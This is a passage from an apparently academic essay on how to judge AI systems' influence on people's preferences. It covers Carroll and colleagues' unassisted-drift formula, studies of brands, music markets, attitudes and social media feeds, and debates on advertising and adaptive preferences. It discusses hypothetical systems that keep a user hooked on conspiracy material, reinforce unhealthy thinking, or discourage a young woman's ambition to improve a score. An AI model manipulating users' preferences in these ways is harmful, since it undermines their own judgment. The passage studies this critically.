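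The most serious objection to authenticity is a regress. Maya judges her new tastes by her older values, which she acquired from parents, teachers and friends, and she judged those people by still older values. If we trace this back far enough, we reach a child who chose nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) grants that everything we do responds to circumstances we don't control. Michael McKenna calls children's first values "just dumb luck". If everyone's values begin outside them, it is unclear why Maya's upbringing should count as hers and the app's recommendations as foreign.

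Callard (2018) describes a related puzzle in *The Problem of Self-Creation*. A person's new values either continue her old ones, in which case she is only working out who she already was, or break with them, in which case the change is not her doing. Callard answers that a person's values can depend on an end she is still moving towards, as when somebody works at appreciating music that she can't yet fully enjoy. A good teacher can help with this work without taking it over, and presumably good software can too.

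Mele replies to the regress with a case about a child. Mickey is a nice little boy who isn't yet responsible for anything he does. Overnight, manipulators give him the values of a rascal, and the next morning he gleefully does something unkind. Blaming him seems unfair, even though luck gave him his earlier values too. He had learned from the consequences of his actions and adjusted a little. His old values were very different, and without the manipulators he would hardly have behaved this way. A history can therefore belong to someone in the sense that matters even if she did not start it.

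This reply is convincing, but it protects a history without manipulation, which is not the same as a history without AI. A separate problem is that a want that has shrunk to fit limited options could also pass such a test. The argument supports the justifying use for changes that came about in the right way, whatever their source. It gives little support to the measuring use, since a baseline doesn't show how a change came about.

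### Room to outgrow old preferences

1. People should be able to outgrow their preferences.
2. A system that serves a person's starting preferences works against changes she would otherwise have undergone.
3. A system that follows her unassisted drift leaves room for those changes.
4. So unassisted drift is a better reference point than frozen preferences.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) show that a system that serves a user's frozen preferences and ignores later changes can still have an incentive to influence what the user wants. Suppose Bob already enjoys conspiracy material when the system learns his tastes. The best policy by those tastes is to keep exposing him to it and, if he loses interest, to draw him back in, whatever he now wants. Asking him again every few months may not help, because he will say he wants more if he is still under that influence. In another of their examples,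 a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a user, Charlie, while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It then encourages those patterns, even if he would have come to question them.

Scoring the system by unassisted drift is meant to avoid this. The 2024 paper writes the score as:

Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) × R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

R_θ is the score that a person in cognitive state θ would give to what happens at step t, when the system takes action a in situation s. The formula weights each score by the probability that the person would be in that state at step t if the system always did nothing. If Maya had a 30% chance of giving up meat by June without the app, the system scores a steak recipe in June by giving 30% weight to the score she would give it as a vegetarian and 70% to the score she would give it as a meat-eater.

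This helps Charlie only if he would have questioned his thinking unaided. If he would have stayed stuck, his unassisted preferences are as bad a guide as his starting ones, and he presumably turned to a therapy chatbot because he was stuck. The formula can also push people off the path they would have taken without AI. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it would not make him happy. Left alone, he never tries and goes on wanting to be one, so a system that follows his unassisted preferences will urge him to try. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the system keeps encouraging him, because if he had never tried, he would still want to be one.

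A defender can respond by using the drift to limit what the system may do, instead of to judge its actions. The system must then leave the probabilities of a person's possible paths exactly as they would have been without it, but it may please her as much as it can within that limit. Derek's assistant would no longer push him into poetry. The rule has a major drawback, since Carroll and colleagues found that doing nothing was the only optimal policy under it in most of their examples.

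The argument most strongly supports using unassisted change as a baseline for measuring AI's influence. If an AI keeps someone's preferences from changing as they otherwise would have, that influence shows up against this baseline but would be missed by comparing the person only with their earlier preferences. The argument does less to justify giving unassisted change priority, because it shows only that letting preferences drift is better than freezing them.

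### One change by four routes

Holding the change fixed and varying its source can show what the arguments rely on. Suppose Maya could come to give up meat in four ways, to the same degree and with the same satisfaction. In the first case, a vegetarian friend cooks for her, explains why she doesn't eat meat and hopes Maya will join her. In the second, a random feed includes several films about farming. In the third, an advertising agency runs a campaign for a maker of meatless meals. In the fourth, a chatbot that she asks for recipes suggests more and more meatless ones and mentions conditions on farms.

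| Route | AI involved | Aim to change her | Sources | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | No | Yes, openly | One | The friend, to Maya herself |
| Random feed | No, chance selects | None | Many writers | Hardly anyone |
| Advertising agency | No | Yes, for a client | One campaign | The agency, mostly to its client |
| Chatbot | Yes | Depends on its training | One | Its developer, in principle |

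A rule that gives priority to unassisted drift accepts the friend's influence and the agency's equally, because both would have reached Maya without the chatbot. Most people would distinguish between them, which suggests that the absence of AI isn't what matters. Maya would also have the same complaint about a misleading advert whether the agency's staff wrote it by hand or used a language model, and she would have no complaint if her friend looked up the facts about farming with a chatbot and passed them on accurately.

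The presence of an aim matters more, but it depends on the kind of aim. The friend openly wants to change Maya, and hardly anyone minds. She would also stop if Maya showed her that her reasons were wrong, whereas the agency is content as long as Maya buys the meals, whatever her reasons. This difference fits a view reported in the encyclopedia's entry on *Personal Autonomy*, that an influence undermines self-government when it makes a person's reasoning less sensitive to the reasons that actually apply. An aim that bypasses her judgment is also more dangerous than an accident, because someone who fails one way can try another. The chatbot resembles the friend more than the agency if its training rewards accurate answers, but if its training rewards meals sold, it resembles the agency and has the added advantage of knowing what Maya worries about.

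Having several sources protects Maya, but it doesn't make any one influence acceptable. She is entitled to her friend's company without a second opinion, and nine more agencies selling meatless meals would not improve the first one's campaign. Hearing from somebody who disagrees helps her, and she needs that most when a source doesn't care whether she is right. Accountability also protects her without making an influence acceptable. An agency that admits to a deceptive advert and pays a fine has still deceived her. Accountability probably matters most for the chatbot, since Maya sees only her own conversations and cannot tell whether it is nudging a million other people the same way.

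These judgments rest on intuitions about four invented cases. Someone who distrusts every deliberate attempt to change another person's tastes will judge influence only by its aim, and so must also object to the friend. Everyone else will care mainly about whether the influence works through Maya's own judgment, and will treat rival voices and accountability as safeguards for when it doesn't. The random feed, which comes closest to the 2022 paper's idea of natural change, has no aim that could bypass her judgment. It also involves nobody who knows her, wishes her well or can answer when she asks why.

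## How advertising, media and other people shape unassisted change

The four routes by which Maya might give up meat rest on the assumption that friends, adverts and feeds can change what people want. Anyone who measures an AI system against unassisted drift needs rough empirical estimates of how strongly these influences change preferences, how long the change lasts and which way it goes. Researchers have studied shoppers, music listeners, survey respondents and social media users, and the amount of drift they found depends heavily on the kind of preference.

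### Brands that people grew up with

Everyday groceries are a good test of influence because competing brands often differ very little. Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2010) point out in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* that people often can't identify their preferred brand in a blind tasting, yet most people typically buy a single brand of beer, cola or margarine.

The three economists wanted to know how much of this loyalty comes from a person's past. That is hard to tell for someone who has always lived in one place, because the brands she grew up with are also the ones on the shelves today. It is easier to tell for people who move to another US state, because the prices, available brands and adverts around them change at once, while their memories and habits do not.

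More than 38,000 households scanned the barcodes of their purchases between October 2006 and October 2008, and household members reported in a survey where they were born and when they had moved. For each of 238 product categories, the researchers calculated the leading brand's share of purchases of the two best-selling brands.

When people moved to a new state, about 60% of the gap between buying habits in their old state and the new one closed immediately. Half of the remaining gap took more than twenty years to close, and a difference was still detectable after fifty. If the leading coffee has 50% of the market where a woman was born and 70% where she now lives, she would buy it about 62% of the time on arrival and about 66% some two decades later. People who moved after the age of 25 also shifted toward the habits of their new state, so these tastes aren't fixed in childhood.

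The quick jump may not be a change in taste. If Maya moved, she might buy a different mustard in her first week only because it was cheaper or had more shelf space. In the researchers' stricter analysis, prices, retailers' adverts and in-store displays together explained about a fifth of the differences between markets. The slow part looks more like a preference shift, and it is why past experience accounts for roughly 40% of the differences between states. *The evolution of brand preferences*, the later journal version, keeps this figure.

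Past experience mattered more in the quarter of categories with the most advertising, and for products that people consume together from a labelled package, such as beer, crisps and ketchup. Bronnenberg and colleagues used their own judgement to decide which products were socially visible, and they warn against reading either pattern as cause and effect. Loyalty also persisted in categories with little advertising, so habit probably explains some of it on its own.

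The study also helps explain why experiments on advertising so often find no effect, or one that fades within a few weeks or months. A brief campaign can change preferences very little even though decades of exposure change them a lot. In the researchers' model, a price cut that lifts a brand from 50% to 56% of purchases for one year leaves it at 50.1% afterwards. But if a brand has the market to itself for five years, a rival that then takes 60% of the shelf space still needs more than ten years to catch up.

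Political advertising in the last weeks of an election is a brief campaign of this kind. A research brief from the Cato Institute reports that $1,000 of extra spending on Facebook and Instagram adverts in 2020 gained a party at most 30 net votes, counting both new voters and people who changed sides. It concludes that these adverts had at most a minimal effect on political outcomes. It doesn't cover the effects of years of political advertising.

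One worry about the brand study is that people who move may differ from people who stay. The researchers could check this for only 226 households, which moved during the roughly two years of data. Before they moved, the most recent movers bought much as other people in their birth state did. The researchers also looked at 52 pairs of brands launched in 1955 or later. People who had moved before a pair's launch bought like their new neighbours, as expected if exposure to the brands is what matters. The researchers can't tell from the data whether people come to like a familiar brand more or only come to believe it is better, and they use "brand preference" for both.

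### Other people's choices

A friend's example can change Maya's tastes, but this influence is hard to measure because friends usually resemble each other to begin with. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) avoided this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by building a small music market on a website. Visitors, mostly teenagers and young adults, saw a menu of 48 songs by unknown bands, which they could listen to, rate and download for free.

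The researchers randomly assigned 14,341 visitors to different versions of the site. A fifth saw only the names of the bands and songs, while the rest also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. In each experiment, the researchers split this larger group among eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people, each with its own download counts starting from zero. The worlds therefore show eight ways the same market could develop, with the same songs and the same sort of people.

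In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among people who could not see the counts. The hits also differed from world to world. Both effects grew in a second run of the experiment, which ranked the songs by popularity instead of scattering them across the screen in random order.

Quality still mattered somewhat. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by how well it did among people who chose without seeing the counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. If the same is true of what Maya reads and eats, how her preferences change without AI depends partly on what happened to become popular early among the people around her.

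The experiment is limited evidence about preferences. The typical visitor listened to one song and downloaded none, so a minority of keen users produced most of the results. Songs with higher ratings were more likely to be downloaded, which suggests that the choices reflected liking, but each download was a choice on a single occasion, and nobody checked whether the liking lasted. However, the researchers expect social influence to be far stronger outside the experiment, where marketing, reviews and media attention add to it.

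*Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment on the same kind of market, tested what happens when information about other people's choices is false. The researchers turned the popularity ranking upside down, so that unpopular songs appeared popular, and let 12,207 people choose. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, even though participants were free to ignore the counts and the songs had not changed.

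### How much attitudes change

People's views on abortion, race or the role of government may be harder to change than their choice of ketchup or a free song, where they have little at stake. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) looked for lasting change in 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Between 2006 and 2014, the survey interviewed some people three times each over four years.

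The difficulty is that people often give different answers to the same question for no lasting reason. They misread it, or they have just watched the news. Kiley and Vaisey separated these wobbles from real change by asking which earlier answers best predict the third one. If people really change their minds, the second answer should be the best guide, because it already includes whatever changed them. If people wobble around a fixed opinion, the first answer should be just as useful as the second. The method fits this formula to each question:

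third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

φ (phi) is the weight on the second answer. It is 0.5 when both earlier answers are equally informative and rises towards 1 when changes last. β (beta) measures how consistent people's answers are overall, and α (alpha) is a constant that applies to everyone.

For most questions, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6, and 75 of the 183 showed no evidence of lasting change. One question asked whether a woman who has been raped should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of those changes had been temporary fluctuations, about 129 people would have given the new answer again in the third interview. Instead, 147 did, a difference of 18 people, or less than 1% of the sample, and this question was above average for lasting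 change. The estimated share of people whose answers changed lastingly did not exceed 5% on any question.

The exceptions help identify what causes lasting change. All six questions about gay rights showed it, during a period when Barack Obama and other political leaders came out in favour of same-sex marriage. Changes in behaviour that other people help sustain, such as going to church or meeting friends in a bar, lasted better than changes in private opinion. On 22 questions the amount of lasting change differed with age, and on most of these adults of about thirty or younger changed more. Maya's vegetarianism looks more likely to last than her opinion of the government, because her closest friend will be eating with her and can help sustain it.

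A society's views can change even if most adults' views barely do. In 1972, more than 40% of American adults surveyed supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the survey dropped the question. Kiley and Vaisey think much of this kind of change comes from older people dying and younger people with different views replacing them. They contrast two recent shifts in public opinion. Many individuals changed their minds about same-sex marriage, but opinion on legalising marijuana shifted mainly because the makeup of the population changed.

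A national trend is a poor guide to one person's unassisted drift. A designer who used it to forecast what Maya would have thought without the app would usually overstate how much she would have changed, and would then wrongly conclude that the app had made her change less.

Two features of the method make attitudes look more stable than they are. Errors in recording answers look the same as wobbles, so they pull φ towards 0.5. The method also can't detect a shift that moves everyone the same distance in the same direction, as a nationwide message might, because the constant α absorbs it.

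Other researchers disagree about how stable adults are. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six long-running panel studies and points to growing evidence that attitudes and values change after major life transitions. According to *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, the dispute arises partly because researchers have asked whether people change when they should have asked how much. Both sides could be right about Maya, whose opinions may hardly change in four ordinary years and then change a good deal when she has a child.

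### Leaving Facebook

Surveys record what happens when nobody interferes, but they can't show which influence caused it. Experiments that pay people to leave a social media platform come closer to testing what happens "without the system". *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) reports such an experiment on Facebook, run before the 2018 US midterm elections. The researchers asked 2,743 users how much money they would want for deactivating their accounts for four weeks, then randomly chose some of them to do it and verified that they had.

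People who left Facebook also spent less time on other social media, and more time watching television alone and socialising. This supports the guess, in the example of Maya's three baselines, that television would fill some of the hours the app took up. It also means that experiments of this kind compare Facebook with whatever people do instead. Gauthier and colleagues report that leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation, but part of that effect may come from the activities that replaced it.

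After the experiment's four weeks, the payment users would accept to stay off Facebook had fallen by 14%, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media*. Some of the desire to use Facebook therefore seems to come from using it. A company that defended its product by citing users' desire for it would be relying partly on its own influence.

In a later, larger experiment during the 2020 presidential election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues randomly assigned some of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users to deactivate their accounts (*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, 2024). Nieman Lab's *People who got off Facebook for 6 pivotal weeks in 2020* (2024) describes it as the largest study of its type to date.

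Six weeks away had little or no effect on people's political views, their dislike of the other party or their beliefs about election fraud. People who left Facebook may have been less likely to vote for Donald Trump, but this result fell short of the threshold Allcott and colleagues had set in advance for what would count as a finding.

These results fit the picture of adults whose opinions settle early, but they don't show that Facebook has no influence on politics. People who joined years before the experiment brought whatever they had already learned there into the weeks without it. And when Maya leaves a platform, her friends and her newspaper stay on it, so the experiment measures the effect of one person leaving. Removing the platform entirely would also change things for everyone she talks to.

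### Switching a feed on and off

A less drastic test is to keep people on the platform and change only how it chooses what they see. In the experiment with Meta mentioned earlier, Andrew Guess and co-authors replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with a chronological one during the 2020 election. They published the results in 2023 as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* According to Gauthier and colleagues, the change substantially altered the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes.

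Because that experiment only switched the algorithm off, it would have missed an effect that outlasted the algorithm. The 2023 experiment on X could at least test switching it on as well as off, because X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. Of the 4,965 people who completed the experiment, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one. The researchers then paid each person to use a feed chosen at random.

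The table shows how switching changed the share of people, in percentage points, compared with people who kept the feed they already had.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Holds a negative view of Ukraine's president, Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
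| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

None of the changes in the right-hand column is distinguishable from zero. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. That would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile, a modest shift over seven weeks. If switching the algorithm off reversed this shift, the index should have fallen by about 0.12. It rose by 0.02, and the reported uncertainty is small enough to rule out a fall that large.

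Gauthier and colleagues suggest a mechanism. The algorithm showed people 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists than the chronological feed did. Some people who were new to the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in their chronological feed, because it shows posts from the accounts a user follows. After the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts was about 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had tried the algorithm than in those of people who had not, so switching back would not have restored what they used to see.

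This is good evidence that the algorithm's effects can outlast it, but the experiment switched the algorithm on for one group and off for another. Most people in the second group had never left the default. The researchers adjusted for age, education, race and other characteristics, but the difference between the two groups remained. They acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to a new one. A cleaner test would switch the algorithm on for people who had never used it, switch it off after a few months and follow them for a year.

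The shift was concentrated among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. Which party people identified with and how much they disliked the other side did not change. Only about 85% of participants said they had mostly stuck to their assigned feed, so the effect of using it consistently may be somewhat larger. X's algorithm and owner in the summer of 2023 may also differ from those of other platforms and years.

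If the asymmetry is real, it is a problem for any baseline that starts today. Suppose a company tells a regulator that it switched off the algorithm for some users last month and found no difference between their politics and those of users who still have it. That could be true even if the algorithm had changed people's politics when they first joined. The users without the algorithm would still show the old effect, and the comparison would count it as part of their unassisted change.

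### People who never use the system

This problem can arise between people as well as over time. Maya's neighbour may refuse to use chatbots but still hear their arguments from friends, read articles that journalists wrote with them and choose from recipes that chatbots made popular. None of the experiments described here measured how AI changes people who don't use it, but the music market experiment suggests one way it could. False popularity counts changed people's choices just by showing them what others appeared to like.

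Comparing a chatbot's users with non-users can understate its effect, because users influence the people around them. Suppose that 10% of a town would be vegetarian if chatbots did not exist. Half the town starts using a chatbot that praises meatless meals, and 20% of that half end up vegetarian. The other half never uses it, but 12% end up vegetarian, up from the expected 10%, because more of their friends are. A researcher who compares the two groups will report that the chatbot raised vegetarianism by 8 percentage points. It actually raised it by 10 points among users and 2 points among non-users, but the researcher has counted those 2 points as part of the baseline.

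The researcher could avoid the error by assigning whole towns, schools or workplaces to have the chatbot or not, just as the music experiment assigned people to separate worlds. This is much harder than assigning individuals. But a larger experiment on individuals wouldn't remove the error, because people with and without the chatbot in the same town would still influence each other.

The inaction policy also becomes ambiguous, because "the system does nothing" could mean that the chatbot never speaks to Maya or that it never speaks to anyone. Under the first reading, what she picks up from her friends' conversations with it counts as unassisted. This leaves out some of the chatbot's influence, and leaves out more as more people use it.

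### Forecasting the drift

Researchers who want to train or judge a system against unassisted drift have to predict that drift, and the evidence supports some predictions much better than others. For adults' opinions over a few years, the best forecast is usually little change. Holding someone's preferences fixed, which Farquhar and colleagues suggest when designers expect little change, would therefore be a fair approximation for many political and moral attitudes, but a poor one for people in their early twenties, for issues on which political leaders are changing sides, or for tastes in food after a move.

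In markets where people copy each other, a forecast may give little more than a range of outcomes. The eight music worlds began alike and ended with different hits, so the researchers could not have predicted which song a given world would favour, even with perfect knowledge of the songs and the listeners. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 definition allows for this by using the probabilities of many possible paths. As a result, one person's history isn't enough to tell whether a system influenced her. If Maya ends the year fond of a band that most versions of her would never have heard of, the cause may be the app or chance. Telling the two apart requires many users, with a randomly chosen group going without the app.

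Movers drifted towards the brands that dominated their new state, listeners towards songs that already had downloads, and newcomers to X's algorithm towards the politics of the accounts it promoted. In each case people moved towards what their surroundings made prominent, though this doesn't show whether their preferences got better or worse. It does mean that whoever controls prominence, such as a retailer who allocates shelf space or a company that runs a feed, can influence the drift. Whether this origin counts against the resulting preferences is a separate question.

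How these influences add up over a lifetime is unknown. The brand study covers decades but is limited to groceries, and the experiments on feeds, which cover politics, lasted only weeks. No experiment has randomly assigned people to live with or without advertising for decades. The evidence also comes almost entirely from the United States. The data on brands, music and attitudes date from 2004 to 2014, which is partly an advantage because chatbots were not yet in wide use. Anyone repeating those studies now could not assume that the participants, or their friends, had been living without AI.

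## Whether wants produced by others can set a standard

Critics argue that the way preferences would change without AI cannot set the standard for judging other influences, because those changes follow whatever a person's surroundings make prominent. They see no reason why a chatbot should avoid changing a want that advertisers, broadcasters or poverty produced. They assume that a want loses authority because of where it came from, an assumption economists debated long before recommender systems existed.

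### Galbraith's dependence effect

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his book *The Affluent Society*, set out to show that rich countries overrate the production of consumer goods. Textbooks of the time took people's wants as given and asked only how to satisfy them. His case against this runs as follows:

1. The usual reason for producing more goods is that people urgently want them.
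2. A want is urgent only if it is original to the person who has it.
3. In a rich society, production creates more and more of the wants that it satisfies. This happens passively, because one person's purchases become a neighbour's wishes, and actively, because firms advertise.
4. So the urgency of those wants cannot justify the production.

He concludes that economists can no longer assume that more production leaves people better off, since it may only bring more wants to satisfy. He doesn't claim that the extra goods are worthless.

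To support the second premise, Galbraith observes that nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food. He argues that advertisers can persuade only people who are so far from physical want that they don't already know what they want, so whatever advertisers sell cannot be urgent. This is a poor test, because a man with dangerously high blood pressure may feel no need for treatment until somebody tells him about it, yet his need is urgent.

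Galbraith's most memorable example doesn't depend on that premise. He imagines demons that attack a man every morning and fill him with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. Anyone who found him the goods would deserve applause, even though the passions came from outside him. The problem arises if the man raised the demons himself and his efforts to satisfy them stir them up further. Galbraith also accepts that wants with frivolous or even immoral origins can be worth satisfying. He objects here to the circular reasoning of a producer that justifies its work by wants the work created. He compares it to a town doctor who knocks down pedestrians to keep the hospital full while a kindly citizen collects money for more beds.

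The chapter therefore contains two arguments. The first, that only original wants count, rules out almost all the changes in Maya's preferences that would happen without AI, along with most of what anyone has ever wanted. The second, an objection to circular justification, is narrower and better. Under it, the delivery company can't defend its adverts by pointing out how much Maya now enjoys delivered dinners. But the chatbot's developer, who didn't create her taste for them, can take it into account without arguing in a circle.

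So even the better argument does not rule out using wants produced by advertisers as a standard for other people's influence. But it does show that a rule that treats the drift as acceptable is odd, because the rule would protect Maya's appetite from the chatbot's advice even though the company that produced the appetite could not cite it in its own defence. If one firm sold the adverts and also ran the chatbot, the chatbot would be judged by wants that the firm's own adverts had produced.

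### Hayek's reply

Friedrich Hayek, an economist best known for defending free markets, replied in a 1961 essay reprinted in *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025). He agrees that people would want almost none of the comforts of civilisation if others did not provide them, and thinks the only innate wants are probably those for food, shelter and sex. But if a desire is unimportant because it is learned, he argues, then the whole cultural achievement of humanity is unimportant too. Nobody wanted novels before somebody wrote them, and Hayek did not develop his taste for Jane Austen by himself. Schools set out to make children like poetry, and hardly anyone thinks this makes the children's enjoyment worthless.

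This is a convincing answer to the claim that only original wants count, but a much weaker one to the objection to circular justification. A school that defended its poetry lessons only by saying that its pupils ended up liking poetry would be reasoning just as Galbraith describes. Schools usually also describe what poetry offers a reader, which is a claim about poetry rather than about how strongly pupils want it.

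Hayek also complains that phrases such as "production creates the wants" suggest more than Galbraith has shown. Every producer tries to influence consumers, but its success depends on what its rivals do and on many other influences. Producers' uncoordinated efforts together form only one part of the environment in which people acquire their tastes. Hayek concedes that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want.

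Hayek was writing about sellers of goods, who could not choose what else their customers saw. He thought even consumers exposed to a single producer would be safe, because the example of other people would soon offset the pressure. A recommender that selects everything in Maya's feed, records her reactions and adjusts comes closer to that case, though she still has friends and newspapers. In the music market experiment, songs falsely presented as popular became popular, which gives some reason to doubt that other people's example would offset the pressure.

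Anyone defending unassisted drift can use Hayek to answer the objection that advertisers and neighbours produced it, but the same reasoning also applies to wants that come from software. If learning from others does not count against Maya's taste for delivered dinners, learning from a chatbot does not by itself count against her taste for lentils. Defenders of unassisted drift therefore need another reason to give it priority.

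### Arrington and Crisp on persuasive advertising

Even if a want is no worse for coming from other people, the way they produced it may matter. *Advertising and Behavior Control*, by the philosopher Robert Arrington (1982), defends advertisers on this question. Arrington describes seeing a commercial for a product that darkens grey hair and suddenly wanting to be young again. Following Hayek, he argues that the commercial can have caused this desire without making it any less his own. He gives his liking for Erik Satie's music as another example, saying that he hadn't always had it but that it was truly his from the moment it struck him.

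Arrington uses Harry Frankfurt's idea of a second-order desire, which is much like a meta-preference, to tell which desires are a person's own. On this view, if a kleptomaniac wants to steal but also wants to be rid of that urge, the urge is not truly his. Arrington thinks most desires that come from adverts pass this test, and his main evidence is that he often buys the same product again without regret.

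Arrington also asks whether advertisers control their customers. On his definition, one person controls another's behaviour if three conditions hold:

- the controller intends the other person to act in a certain way;
- that intention is effective in bringing the act about;
- the controller intends to ensure that all the necessary conditions of the act are satisfied.

Advertisers usually don't meet the last condition, because they attach products to desires that customers already have, such as a desire for youth or adventure. In a footnote he accepts that advertisers who intentionally moulded people's basic desires would to that extent be controlling those people, but he sees no clear evidence that advertisers do this.

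Roger Crisp (1987), in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*, examines the same concepts and reaches the opposite conclusion. He holds that persuasive advertising manipulates people without their knowledge and for no good reason, and that it causes desires in a way that removes the possibility of decision. He adds that people have a strong second-order desire not to be manipulated without knowing it. A woman who keeps buying a lipstick because adverts have linked it in her mind with adventure may never have rejected her desire for it, but if she doesn't know how she acquired that desire, she has had no real chance to reject it.

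Crisp is right that repeat purchases prove little, since successful hidden influence would leave customers just as contented. His verdict on persuasive advertising in general is harder to accept, because most adults know that adverts are meant to sell them something and, as Arrington points out, a feeling of glamour may be part of what they are paying for. The evidence for hidden influence was also weak. Arrington repeats a story about a New Jersey cinema that sold more ice cream by flashing adverts too briefly for the audience to notice. The best-known claim of this kind, made by the market researcher James Vicary in 1957, turned out to be a publicity stunt.

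Villarán (2015), in *Irrational Advertising and Moral Autonomy*, also finds the autonomy criticism weak. He distinguishes it from the Kantian criticism that manipulative advertising treats people merely as means. If the Kantian criticism is correct, the wrong is in the advertiser's behavior. That is a good reason to restrain advertisers, but it doesn't show that Maya's resulting taste for delivered dinners is a bad guide to what she wants now.

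Neither side of this debate treats AI as a special case. By Arrington's test, most of the wants Maya picks up from adverts are her own, as are most of those from her app. By Crisp's test, her unassisted drift already includes wants produced by manipulation, so a designer who keeps her close to that drift keeps her close to those wants too. Arrington's footnote may count more strongly against recommenders than against adverts, because a system that first changes a user's basic interests and then serves the new ones does more than appeal to existing interests. It is unclear, though, whether a trained system, or the company behind it, intends the change in the sense his definition requires.

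### Wants that shrink to fit

Advertising mostly adds wants, whereas poverty and exclusion can take them away. An adaptive preference is a want that has shrunk or changed to fit a person's limited options. The social theorist Jon Elster made the idea famous in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If all that matters is whether wants are satisfied, a fence around the vine does the fox no harm. Elster objects that the fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion cannot justify the fence.

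Elster distinguishes the fox, whose preferences change without his awareness, from someone who deliberately trains herself to want less, as a Stoic might. He also distinguishes the fox's change from learning, as when a person tries city life and finds that she prefers the country. Sour-grapes preferences tend to reverse when the option becomes available again, while preferences based on experience usually last, which helps to tell them apart.

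The economist Amartya Sen found a similar pattern in long-term deprivation. He argued that people with little hope of improvement often limit their desires to what seems possible, so measures of their satisfaction understate what they lack. He cited a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine struck, in which nearly half of the widowers but fewer than 3% of the widows called their health poor or indifferent, although widows were generally more deprived. The survey recorded how people judged their health, not what they wanted, but someone who doesn't think she is ill is unlikely to want a doctor.

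In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who lacked a reliable supply of clean water but did not consider their conditions unhealthy. After a government programme reached their village, they began to demand clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker. Without the programme, they would presumably have continued to accept their conditions. Nussbaum argues that because people's satisfaction can be misleading, governments should judge their situation mainly by a list of capabilities, the things everyone should be able to do and be.

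However, wants that fit limited options are not always suspect. Donald Bruckner, in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), argues that many of them are fully rational. A runner who ruins her knee, for example, may come to love swimming. She would not have taken it up with a healthy knee, but nobody should try to talk her out of it. Bruckner's test is whether the person herself endorses the preference on reflection. The test works for the swimmer, but it is less reliable when the pressures that shrank a want also affect the person's reflection on it.

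Serene Khader mainly defends people who have adaptive preferences. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she limits the worrying kind to preferences that are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that formed under conditions bad for flourishing, and that the person would probably change under better conditions and after scrutiny. She denies that having them means a general lack of autonomy. A mother who always eats last may care a good deal about her own health but depend on her husband's goodwill to survive. An outsider who decides that she has been brainwashed mistakes a compromise she has made for something she believes. Khader thinks that outsiders who suspect an adaptive preference should deliberate with the person about what ought to change, and that their suspicion does not entitle them to overrule her.

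### The woman who would have given up study

Suppose Ruth, who is eighteen, wants to train as a nurse. Her family expects her to stay at home and look after her brothers, and nobody she knows has been to college. Without AI, she would probably come to sincerely accept within three years that study is not for her. But she has a chatbot that helps her with chemistry and answers her questions about entry requirements and grants, and at twenty-one she still wants to be a nurse.

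Suppose too that her chance of still wanting this at twenty-one was 10% without the chatbot and is 70% with it. Under Carroll and colleagues' 2024 definition, the chatbot influences her, which is true and implies no criticism. But the 2022 approach penalises distance from the unassisted path, so it would count Ruth's resignation as the safe outcome and her continued ambition as the deviation. A system trained this way could improve its score by discouraging her.

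Compared with what would have happened without AI, the chatbot has locked Ruth in to her old ambition, much as the app's steak recipes kept Maya eating meat. But this comparison cannot show that the two women would have changed for different reasons. Maya's friend would have given her reasons she could weigh, while Ruth would have given up because college seemed closed to her.

Scoring the chatbot by Ruth's unassisted preferences leads to a strange result. Suppose the ambitious Ruth would give each piece of encouragement +1, the resigned Ruth would give it −1, and silence scores 0. Suppose also that, without the chatbot, her chance of remaining ambitious would fall steadily from 100% to 10% over the three years. After 20 months, it would drop below 50% and encouragement would have a negative expected score. The chatbot would then do best to stop mentioning college, even if the real Ruth were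 still asking about it.

The more cautious rule of unambiguous desirability also fails Ruth, because it gives every possible version of her a veto. If the resigned Ruth would find talk of college upsetting, her objection alone would rule it out.

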